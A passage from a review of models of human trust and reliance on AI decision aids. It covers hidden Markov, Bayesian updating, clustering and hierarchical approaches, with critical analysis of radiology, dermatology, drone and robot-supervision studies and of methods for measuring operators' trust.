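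Participants who relied more on direct accumulation also reported more trust in the aid. Loft suggests that direct accumulation is one way trust affects decisions. But a correlation across participants cannot establish that trust caused the reliance, because someone who quickly follows a reliable aid and is usually right may come to trust it as a result.

An evidence accumulation model accounts for response times as well as acceptance rates. It can therefore distinguish an operator who studies the display before accepting an aid's advice from one who accepts it as soon as it appears, even if both accept the same share of recommendations. However, the model covers only a single decision, so explaining why an operator's use of the aid changes from one day to the next requires a separate account.

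### Moving between hidden states of trust

A hidden Markov model can describe changes over a series of decisions. It assumes that a person is always in one of a few hidden states and may move to another after each event. In the Beta model and the delta rule, trust moves along a continuous scale in response to the system's successes and failures. In a hidden Markov model, a person can jump from high to low trust, even when the system has made no error.

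*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) uses three states, labelled low, medium and high trust. The model gives the probability that a person starts in each state, based on their background and the first task. It also gives the probability that they accept the AI's recommendation in their current state, and the probability that they move to another state before the next task. These last two probabilities also depend on the details of the task, the stakes, whether the AI was right last time, and whether the person accepted its advice then.

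An observer could infer an operator's trust state from their decisions. Suppose the operator accepts 95% of recommendations in a high-trust state and 40% in a low-trust state, and the observer initially thinks there is an 80% chance that trust is high. If the operator rejects a recommendation, that chance falls to 25%, because rejections are twelve times as common in the low-trust state. If the operator accepts the next one without having changed state, it rises to 44%. Li and colleagues instead find the single most likely sequence of states and use it to predict the next decision.

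The data came from 245 people in the United States, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 20 profiles with details such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI also gave an answer, which was right in 15 of the 20 cases, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and, for a wrong one, lost either 5 points (about half of the participants) or 20 (the rest).

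Li and colleagues fitted their model to four-fifths of the participants at a time and tested it on the rest. It predicted individual decisions better than the five models it was compared with. Three of these were general machine-learning methods that did not include a hidden level of trust: logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a neural network. A fourth included a hidden level of trust but updated it with a fixed formula. It sometimes predicted the share of all participants who would accept the AI's advice as well as Li and colleagues' model did, but it was significantly worse at predicting individual decisions.

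The fifth rival treated acceptance as a cost-benefit calculation based on the AI's recent accuracy and the points at stake. Li and colleagues call this an analytical process and their own model an emotional one. The result does not show that people rely on emotion, because the comparison was uneven. The hidden Markov model used information about each participant and each profile that the cost-benefit model did not. The cost-benefit model also left out the participant's own opinion of the case, which any sensible calculation would include.

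Li and colleagues removed parts of their model one at a time to find out which mattered most. Predictions became significantly worse when either changes in trust or the decision to accept no longer depended on feedback on the previous task. Removing the details of the task from the decision to accept made little difference, which suggests that the stakes affected acceptance mainly through trust. When wrong answers had worse consequences, people were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to remain in their current state.

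Feedback had a more surprising effect on trust. For participants who accepted the AI's advice, the table shows how much more or less likely each change in trust was when the advice proved right rather than wrong.

| Trust before | Low trust next | Medium trust next | High trust next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +19.3 points | −23.4 points | +4.1 points |
| Medium | −11.5 points | +12.4 points | −0.9 points |
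| High | −7.4 points | −7.5 points | +14.9 points |

The lower two rows make sense, since people with medium or high trust were less likely to lose it if the advice had been right. But people with low trust were 19 points more likely to stay there after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice. No standard rule for learning about reliability predicts this. It may be a chance result, because people with low trust accept advice less often, which leaves fewer cases. The states may also represent something other than trust. Li and colleagues named them only after fitting the model, based on how often people in each state accepted the AI's advice.

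Some of this acceptance may also be coincidence. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the AI's, would appear to accept its recommendation in 60% of cases (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25).

Li and colleagues note that their model may not work where people get no immediate feedback, or on tasks that require expertise. Many professional settings have both features.

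### Combining two opinions

When a system gives a probability instead of a yes or no, an operator can use it to adjust their own estimate rather than just accept or reject it. Belief-updating models compare the size of this adjustment with the size the evidence justifies.

These models use odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance of disease corresponds to odds of 0.25. Bayes' rule says that new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model adds a weight for how strongly the person responds to the AI:

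final log-odds = own log-odds + weight × log-likelihood ratio of the AI's output

Suppose a radiologist estimates a 20% chance of disease, and the AI then gives an output that is eight times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent.

| Weight on the AI | Radiologist's final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 20% |
| 0.26 | 30% |
| 1 (correct) | 67% |
| 1.5 (overreacts) | 85% |

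The weight of 0.26 comes from an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. For each possible condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

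The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. The AI's predictions helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent, but harmed their performance when it was uncertain.

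Underweighting the AI cannot explain the harm. In the first version of the study, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) proved that a person who gives their own evidence full weight but underweights the AI's never makes a worse decision with the AI's evidence than without it. The AI's evidence moves that person's estimate toward the correct one, but not all the way. If the estimate crosses the threshold between treating and not treating, the correct estimate must be on the same side. Someone who overweights the AI's evidence can overshoot the correct estimate and cross the threshold when they should not. "Worse" here means worse given the available evidence, since a well-founded decision can still turn out badly.

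Agarwal and colleagues' explanation is that radiologists count some evidence twice. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their opinions are based on some of the same evidence. Suppose a condition is present in 20% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI then estimates 40%, based entirely on the same shadow. On its own, the AI's figure is evidence for the condition, because it is higher than 20%. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account and should stay at 30%. If they treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence and give it full weight, they will end up at 53%.

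With a weight of 0.26, they would reach only 36%. Underweighting the AI therefore limits the damage from double counting. If a hospital persuaded its radiologists to give the AI more weight without teaching them to allow for the overlap, some of their decisions would get worse.

Double counting can move an estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure to patients who have both this shadow and the disease, then a prediction of 40% should lower the radiologist's estimate. In the data, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, although correct updating would have lowered them.

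Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights using the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both with and without the AI, and allowed the weight on a radiologist's own evidence to differ from 1. The best-fitting model treated the two opinions as independent, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own evidence. It was the only one of the three models in the main comparison to reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions. The 2023 version, which had 180 radiologists in total, put the weights at 0.29 and 1.10. Both sets of estimates show radiologists underweighting the AI, but they differ on whether radiologists slightly overweight or underweight their own evidence.

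The evidence for double counting is less direct than the evidence that the AI's help was sometimes harmful. Nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed in an X-ray, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated the overlap between the radiologist's information and the AI's statistically, from the probabilities that the radiologist gave without the AI. They assumed that these probabilities captured everything the two opinions had in common, and they did not preregister this part of the analysis. The harm, however, appears in the raw comparisons, and no model in which people use the AI's information correctly can explain it.

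### Underweighting the AI or overrating oneself

People can respond too little to an AI because they underrate its evidence or because they overrate their own. Suppose a person's own evidence justifies an estimate of 30%, and the AI's output again multiplies the odds by eight, so the correct final estimate is 77%. Someone who judges their own evidence correctly but gives the AI a weight of 0.26 will end up at 42%. Someone who gives the AI full weight but overrates their own evidence, and so starts from 10%, will end up at 47%. It would be hard to tell from the final answers alone which mistake each person had made.

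Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) tried to separate the two in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and some saw the probability that a statement was true, as estimated by an AI based on GPT-4o. As in the radiology experiment, people responded too little to the AI. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

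Agarwal and colleagues compared judgements made with and without the AI's assessments to estimate how participants combined those assessments with their own evidence. They concluded that participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's assessments but were far too confident in their own evidence. Participants were wrong on 29% of the statements they called definitely false and on 16% of those they called definitely true.

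This contrasts with the radiology result. One possible reason is that the fact-checkers were not specialists, and people who rarely check facts may judge their own accuracy less well than radiologists who read X-rays every day. The two studies also define the mistakes differently. The radiology model starts from a radiologist's unaided estimate, so any overconfidence already in that estimate would not show up as too much weight on their own evidence. However, the radiology results held when Agarwal and colleagues first corrected the radiologists' estimates for miscalibration, so the definition is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

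During training, evidence of the AI's accuracy should help people who underrate it, but would do little for people who already judge it correctly. The second group would need to see how often they are wrong themselves, especially when they feel certain.

The fact-checking experiment also showed a limitation of the basic formula, which treats a person's own evidence as fixed. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it rated the chance at 50%, so the AI's rating led them to gather less evidence of their own. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this had only a small effect on the quality of participants' evidence. The radiologists, by contrast, took about 4% longer with the AI than without it. Operators would be more tempted to skip a careful check if it took an hour instead of a minute. In such work, a model that assumes the operator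 has already looked at the case could seriously overestimate how many errors they will catch.

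## How much do operators differ, and can they be sorted into types?

Operator models contain parameters, such as the weights on successes and failures in the Beta model, that a modeller has to estimate from people's behaviour or trust ratings. The modeller can estimate one set for everyone, one for each operator, or one for each of a few groups of similar operators.

A single model for all operators can be used from an operator's first day, but it may describe few people well. When Strickland and colleagues fitted learning rules to each participant separately, no rule was best for a majority of participants in any condition. Individual models need a history, which a new operator does not have, and a model fitted to a short history can reflect chance events in one session rather than lasting traits.

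Sorting operators into types is a compromise between using one model for everyone and building a separate model for each person. If operators come in a few types, an engineer only has to work out which type a new operator belongs to. For this to help, the types have to be real, and operators have to stay in the same type from week to week.

### Three types of trust in a threat detector

Guo and Yang proposed three types of people after their drone experiment. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" rose and fell roughly as the Beta model predicts, the trust of "oscillators" swung widely, and "disbelievers" hardly trusted the drones at all. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found the same three types among people who received a series of recommendations from a robot.

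The automation in those experiments was right at least 70% of the time. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, asked whether the types would also appear with a system that was barely useful. Their 130 participants checked 100 sites for threats, with ten seconds for each. At each site, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target and decided whether any of four drone photographs showed a person, but they could see the display for only one task at a time. A detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start, and participants could act on this or switch displays to check the photographs themselves. Each participant's detector had a fixed reliability between 62% and 70%. After every site, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

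Chung and Yang described each person by two numbers. One was the average logarithm of their trust ratings, which is very low for anyone who often gives ratings near zero. The other was the Beta model's typical error in predicting those ratings. They then used k-means clustering, a standard method of grouping similar data points, to divide the participants into three groups. In the table, the typical trust rating is the average logarithm converted back to the original scale.

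| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Typical trust rating (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Typical error of the Beta model | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Tracking score (out of 1,000) | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Detection score (out of 500) | 387 | 402 | 375 |

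Disbelievers spent much more time checking. Compared with Bayesian decision makers, they scored 133 points less on tracking and only 14 more on detection, a difference that could be due to chance. Distrust therefore lowered their total score, but only because of how the experiment awarded points. If detection points had been worth ten times as much, a detection gain of that size would have made up for the tracking loss.

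Low trust was not necessarily a mistake either. For participants with the 62% reliable detector, only ten of the 100 sites contained a threat. The detector signalled "Danger" 44 times and was right eight times, so 18% of its alarms were correct. A participant who ignored the detector and never reported a threat would have been right at 90 sites, compared with 62 for one who always followed it.

The names of the types can also mislead. The Beta model predicted disbelievers' ratings almost as well as those of Bayesian decision makers, but with different settings. For disbelievers, it gave a failure about fifteen times the weight of a success on average, whereas for Bayesian decision makers it gave a failure slightly less weight than a success. An oscillator is anyone whose ratings the Beta model predicts badly. Some oscillators may have been careless with the rating scale, while others may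 have reacted strongly to the latest outcome, as in the two-speed delta rule. A model that gave more weight to recent outcomes might predict the ratings of those who reacted strongly, and they would then no longer count as oscillators.

### Can personality predict an operator's type?

If a questionnaire could reveal someone's type, an engineer would not need to wait for a history. Chung and Yang measured 28 characteristics of each participant before the experiment, and seven of these differed between the groups. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation and tended to be more neurotic. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion, intellect and "masculinity", a scale that measures belief in distinct gender roles. Chung and Yang used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions about their scores. They report that it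 predicted people's types with 70.0% accuracy.

Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" for everyone would also have been right for 70.0% of the participants (91 of 130), so the overall accuracy is no evidence that personality helps.

The tree identified 88% of disbelievers and all of the oscillators, whereas guessing that everyone is a Bayesian decision maker would find none of either. But if the tree's overall accuracy was only 70%, it must have recognised only about 60% of the Bayesian decision makers. About half of the people it classed as disbelievers or oscillators would then have been Bayesian decision makers. Such a tree might still be useful for deciding whom to watch more closely, but not for assigning each operator a model.

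Even these figures probably overstate how accurate the tree would be for new people. Chung and Yang set aside a fifth of the participants (26 people) to test the tree, but no whole number of correct predictions out of 26 gives 70.0%. The percentages do match whole numbers out of 130, which suggests that they include the people used to build the tree. Chung and Yang had also chosen the seven characteristics by comparing all 130 participants, so the test participants had already influenced the tree.

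The link between type and personality may be weak as well. Seven of the 28 comparisons reached statistical significance, when one or two would normally do so by chance, but none of the seven passes a standard correction for making so many comparisons. The most credible of the seven findings is that disbelievers had low expectations of automation, because Bhat and colleagues found this too. Their disbelievers were also less agreeable, but Chung and Yang found no clear difference in agreeableness.

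### Supervisors of a robot search

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, grouped people by how quickly their trust changed. They recruited 51 people to supervise a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres wide. The robots moved in a ring whose size the supervisor set. A wider ring covered the area faster but was worse at confirming survivors. Participants also did subtraction problems for points. They reported whenever their trust rose or fell. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused and prompted them for a report.

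Williams and colleagues modelled trust with a switched linear equation:

*T*(*k* + 1) = *A* × *T*(*k*) + *B* × *P*(*k*) + *G*

*T*(*k*) is trust at step *k*. *P* is the recent rate of finding survivors minus a benchmark based on the rate so far, so it is negative when the search is going badly. *A* sets how much trust carries over from the previous step, *B* sets how strongly trust responds to performance, and *G* raises or lowers trust by a fixed amount at each step. The model is "switched" because it uses one set of values for *A*, *B* and *G* when *P* is negative and another when it is not. Trust can therefore fall quickly and recover slowly, or the reverse, which a linear equation with one set of values cannot reproduce. Extra rules keep trust between 0% and 100%.

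The researchers fitted the equation to each person's first session and grouped people by applying k-means clustering to the two values of *A*. If two people in the same group start with different levels of trust and then see the same events, these values determine how much of that difference remains after 60 steps. The table gives the remaining share for each group. A small share means that trust adjusts quickly.

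| Group | Share of people | Difference left when the search goes badly | Difference left when it goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59% | 89% | 84% |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 48% | 84% |
| Optimistic | 8% | 79% | 17% |

The published percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49. Williams and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other two.

Trust adjusted faster during bad spells in the pessimistic group and during good spells in the optimistic group. But the fitted value of *B* for the pessimistic group is negative in both modes, so finding survivors faster lowers the trust the equation predicts. It is unlikely that a third of supervisors trusted the robots less for doing well. More likely, their trust depended on something the performance measure missed.

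Williams and colleagues then used three kinds of model to predict trust in the second session: one for the whole population, one for each group and one for each individual. They compared each model's largest error for any one person, which was highest for the population model. The pessimistic and optimistic group models had smaller maximum errors than the individual models, which they attribute to overfitting. An individual model is trained on a single session, so it may reproduce quirks of that session that do not recur, while a group model is trained on several people, whose quirks partly cancel out.

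This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The largest error among four optimists will usually be smaller than the largest among all 49 people, even if the group model is no better. A fairer test would compare the average error of the group and individual models for the same people. The researchers also used each person's whole first session to choose their group, which gave the group models information that would not be available for a new operator.

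### Does clustering find types or create them?

Other researchers have divided people differently. Chung and Yang describe an experiment by McMahon and colleagues with a robot whose recommendations were right 70% of the time. Participants fell into two types, "followers", who tended to trust the robot and comply with it, and "preservers", who trusted it less and complied less often. In the automated-driving experiment by Liu and colleagues, "confident" participants started with more trust than "sceptical" ones, lost it more slowly after a failure and regained more of it.

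These types do not correspond neatly because the studies sorted people in different ways. McMahon and colleagues used behaviour, Liu and colleagues used a mix of 12 measures, and Chung and Yang used only trust ratings. A busy person who distrusted the robot but complied anyway could therefore be a follower in one scheme and a disbeliever in another. To find out how far the schemes agree, researchers would have to apply them to the same people.

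K-means also returns groups whether or not the data contain any. The user chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the data points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Suppose people's average trust is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With *k* = 3, the algorithm will split them at about 0.33 and 0.67, and a researcher could call the groups sceptics, moderates and believers. Two people with trust of 0.32 and 0.34 would then belong to different types, although their trust is almost the same.

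Chung and Yang chose three groups with the "elbow rule", which means adding groups until they stop getting much tighter. But this rule can suggest types where there are none. In the evenly spread example, the variation within groups falls to 25% of the original with two groups, 11% with three, 6% with four and 4% with five, so the rule would suggest two or three groups. Williams and colleagues chose three because larger numbers created groups containing a single person. That is a sensible way to get usable groups, but it does not show that there are three types of supervisor.

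Chung and Yang report that all three types appeared at every level of reliability. However, they ran the clustering separately at each level, and an algorithm set to find three groups will return three each time. The similarity of the groups across several experiments is more informative, but Chung and Yang used the same two measures as Guo and Yang, who included one of them, average log trust, because it picks out people who almost always report zero trust.

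Stronger evidence for types would come from testing the same people again on another day, preferably with another system. Researchers would still need to allow for chance agreement. If people were given one of Chung and Yang's labels at random each time, in the proportions 70%, 19% and 11%, 54% of them would get the same label twice. Researchers should also check whether the data have clearer gaps than they would if people varied smoothly, and whether someone's type predicts their later behaviour better than their average trust does.

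### Professionals and members of the public

Researchers can also group people by a trait known in advance, such as medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 members of the public to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI suggested an answer for each photograph and was wrong about two. A separate group of 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of many skin conditions.

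The AI raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Among those who also saw an explanation written by a language model, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. Among those who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level, the rise was 8.6 points and the fall was 14.6. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI and about 33% with it, and wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy.

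In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu attributes this to how people use the AI's explanations. A physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion.

But the results do not establish that the physicians resisted bad advice, because their accuracy without the AI was already low. A physician who would have been wrong alone, and who adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis instead, has been misled without becoming less accurate. This could have happened in almost nine out of ten cases if the physicians were as inaccurate on the photographs that the AI got wrong as on the others.

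Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks are not directly comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed anyone who never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong as "deferential", and found that the share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13).

This measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Participants saw only two or three wrong AI predictions on average. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of getting all of those cases wrong and being counted as deferential. The students may simply have been worse at diagnosis. The same flaw also affects the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

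This study also found that even physicians defer more when they see an AI's answer first. Among physicians who saw language-model explanations, the share of deferential people was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Among members of the public, it was 8.4 points higher on average, though this could be due to chance. If those differences are real, the same operator could be deferential with one interface and not with another.

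Professionals also respond to explanations in different ways. Physicians in the skin study improved least when they saw the language model's explanations, although the difference from seeing only a prediction could be due to chance. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer (2026) reports an experiment with 101 radiologists in which step-by-step explanations improved accuracy by 7.2% compared with a diagnosis alone.

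### Which radiologists benefit from AI?

In an earlier study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that experience did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from an AI. They analysed 140 radiologists who estimated probabilities from chest X-rays with and without an AI, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. They measured error as the distance between these probabilities and the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

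The AI's effect ranged from increasing one radiologist's average error by 1.3 points to reducing another's by 1.4. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the AI could change how some radiologists compared with their colleagues. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit, either separately or together.

Unaided skill did not reliably predict how much a radiologist benefited from the AI either, though a simpler analysis would have suggested that it did. Suppose a radiologist's average error is normally 10 points, but bad luck raises it to 13 on the cases they read without the AI. If the AI makes no difference, their error with it will probably be about 10, and they will appear to have improved by 3 points. A radiologist who was lucky on the unaided cases will appear to have got worse. This effect, called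 regression to the mean, makes the weakest readers seem to benefit most even if nobody benefits. Yu and colleagues avoided it by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.36 points of apparent benefit. With separate cases, the link was no longer statistically significant.

The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the reference answer, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, their errors rose by 16.8. A model of when the AI will be badly wrong could therefore predict a radiologist's error on the next case better than a model of the radiologist's seniority.

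Newer reviews add little support for sorting operators by seniority. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* reports that, after adjusting for scan type, junior clinicians using AI were less accurate than senior clinicians using it. The junior clinicians may also have been less accurate without AI, so this result does not show that they benefited less from it.

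### Borrowing strength across people

Some apparent differences between people are only noise. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 participants each judged 16 listings with advice from an AI, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. With only 16 judgements each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 10 to 12.5 points if everyone had the same true accuracy, somewhere between 50% and 80%. Consistent with this, lasting differences between people in appropriate reliance were almost zero in the paper's statistical model, while differences between listings were large. Participants may still have differed in how often they followed the AI, because two people can accept different amounts of advice and be right equally often.

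Hierarchical models separate lasting differences from noise without dividing people into types. They assume that each person has their own value for, say, the probability of accepting advice, and that these values are spread around a population average. The model estimates the average, the spread and each person's value together. In a simple case, the estimate for one person is:

estimate = *w* × own record + (1 − *w*) × population average

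The weight *w* rises towards 1 as the person's record grows. It also rises faster when people differ more from one another.

Suppose operators accept 70% of a system's recommendations on average, with a standard deviation between operators of 10 percentage points. The variance between operators is then 0.01. The average variance of a single decision by one operator is 0.20 (0.7 × 0.3, minus the variance between operators). The weight after *n* decisions is *n*/(*n* + 0.20/0.01), or *n*/(*n* + 20). The table shows the estimates for an operator who accepts 90% of recommendations.

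| Decisions so far | Weight on the operator's own record | Estimated acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 77% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 87% |
| 500 | 0.96 | 89% |

The estimate for a new operator starts at the population average and gradually shifts toward their own record, so the engineer doesn't have to choose in advance between one model for everyone and one for each person. If operators hardly differ, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the weight on their own record stays near zero and everyone gets almost the same estimate. If the standard deviation between operators were 20 points instead of 10, that weight would be 0.70 after ten decisions.

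Statisticians call this borrowing strength, because data about other people improve the estimate for each individual. Several of the studies above use a version of it. Guo and Yang, and later Chung and Yang, took starting values for each person's Beta model from the other participants. Yu and colleagues pulled each radiologist's estimated benefit towards the average, so that chance would not exaggerate the differences between them. *A race to belief* (2025) applies a hierarchical evidence accumulation model to students choosing between AI and human sources of information. The model can also include personal characteristics. If these predict behaviour, they would give a better starting estimate for a new operator than the average would.

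The starting estimate for a new operator is still very uncertain. In the example, most operators' true acceptance rates would lie between about 50% and 90%, so a designer should plan for that whole range, not just 70%. Pulling estimates towards the average can also hide an unusual operator for a while. Someone who accepts every recommendation would have an estimated rate of only 80% after ten decisions. That delay may be too long if the system can cause serious harm.

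A simple hierarchical model also assumes that people vary smoothly around one average. If a fifth of operators are disbelievers, with few people between them and the rest, the model will at first overestimate every disbeliever's trust. An engineer can allow for this with a mixture model, which gives each operator a probability of belonging to each type and lets people vary within types. Comparing the two models' predictions for new people would test whether including types improves them.

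## Can trust be measured while the operator is working?

A hierarchical model needs data about each new operator, and a system that adapts to its operator needs those data while the operator is working. Researchers infer trust from what operators report, what they do, or what sensors on their bodies record.

### Asking the operator

The most cited trust questionnaire in automation research, by Jian and colleagues, has 12 statements. Yang and colleagues used a version that includes "I am wary of the automated decision aid" and "I can trust the automated decision aid". According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for AI use, McGrath and colleagues validated the 12-statement questionnaire for current AI applications and produced a three-statement version. Scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short version predicted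 people's intention to rely on the system. According to Lee and See, however, people who intend to rely on a system may not do so.

A single score can also combine different beliefs. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, use a model in which people judge someone's ability, integrity and benevolence before trusting them. They argue that automation clearly has ability, but people may not see it as having integrity or benevolence. Yet one of the 12 statements is about the aid's integrity, and operators may interpret that statement in different ways.

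Questionnaires take time to fill in, so researchers usually give them before or after the task. The driving studies in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* recorded drivers' gaze throughout each drive but measured their trust only before and after it. If a driver lost trust halfway through and regained it by the end, the two trust scores could be identical.

A single slider is quicker, so operators can use it during the task. But *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that asking for ratings interrupts people's natural performance. In one satellite surveillance experiment, a slider appeared every 30 seconds, interrupting operators about 21 times in an 11-minute trial.

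Researchers can instead let operators decide when to report their trust. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) asked 65 people to command a robot arm on a simulated space station. The robot ran either an algorithm that always put items in the right place or one that put half of them in the wrong place. Participants could move a trust slider at any time.

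The timing of a rating was meant to show what had changed the person's trust. Participants said afterwards that the robot's performance had influenced them, but whether the robot succeeded had little effect on when they moved the slider. They mostly waited until it had put the item down. The analysis covered only attempts during which people gave a rating, so it does not show whether errors made them more likely to give one.

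If an operator leaves the slider alone, their trust may not have changed, or they may be too busy to report it. In the robot search experiment, Williams and colleagues prompted anyone who went too long without reporting their trust, which brought back the interruption.

### Can giving feedback lower trust?

Asking people to evaluate a system may also change their opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and included 18 images with errors. Some participants only said whether each image was right. Others also corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections.

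People who made corrections trusted the system less at the end and thought it was less accurate. This held whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors made them more memorable. But the people who made corrections also believed the system was learning from them, which could have affected their trust too.

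Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these two factors in an experiment with 107 people, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. Correcting the boxes made people more likely to say that the system had got worse. Its effects on trust and estimated accuracy were not statistically significant, although the abstract says that both fell. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so this was not an independent replication.

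The same paper reports two experiments on a more subjective task. A system classified passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants edited this list, which had no single right answer. Editing had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy among either the 144 crowd workers or the 94 students. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting obvious mistakes draws attention to a system's faults, while editing the word list feels like teaching the system to think as the user does.

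That explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not vary subjectivity within one task. The text system also explained its answers, unlike the face detector. Since the 2026 face experiment found no significant effect on trust either, the contrast between the two tasks is weak.

Rating trust on a slider takes much less effort than redrawing a box, so it may affect operators less. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly varying how often operators give ratings and comparing their reliance at the end. The 2020 study cannot show what happens when operators are asked nothing, because even its comparison group had to judge every image.

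### Why agreement misleads

Researchers can record operators' behaviour without interrupting them, and the simplest measure is how often an operator's final answer matches the machine's. Suppose Nadia judges 100 cases before seeing the machine's answers. She disagrees with it in 20 cases and switches to its answer in 10 of them. Her final agreement rate is 90%, but she switched in only half of the cases where they disagreed. Two other operators could have the same agreement rate for different reasons.

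| Out of 100 cases | Nadia | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement differs from the machine's | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Switches to the machine's answer | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Final answer agrees with the machine's | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Share of disagreements in which they switch | 50% | 0% | 80% |

Tom ignores the machine and Lena usually gives in to it. An agreement rate alone cannot distinguish them.

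Switching also does not show whether the machine's influence was good. Nadia switched to the machine's answer in 10 of the 20 disputed cases. If each case has two possible answers, all 20 of her final answers are right if the machine was right in exactly those 10 cases, and all 20 are wrong if it was wrong in exactly those 10.

Switching can be measured only when there is a disagreement, so measuring it takes many cases. With 10 switches in 20 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for Nadia's switching rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 96 disagreements, or 480 cases.

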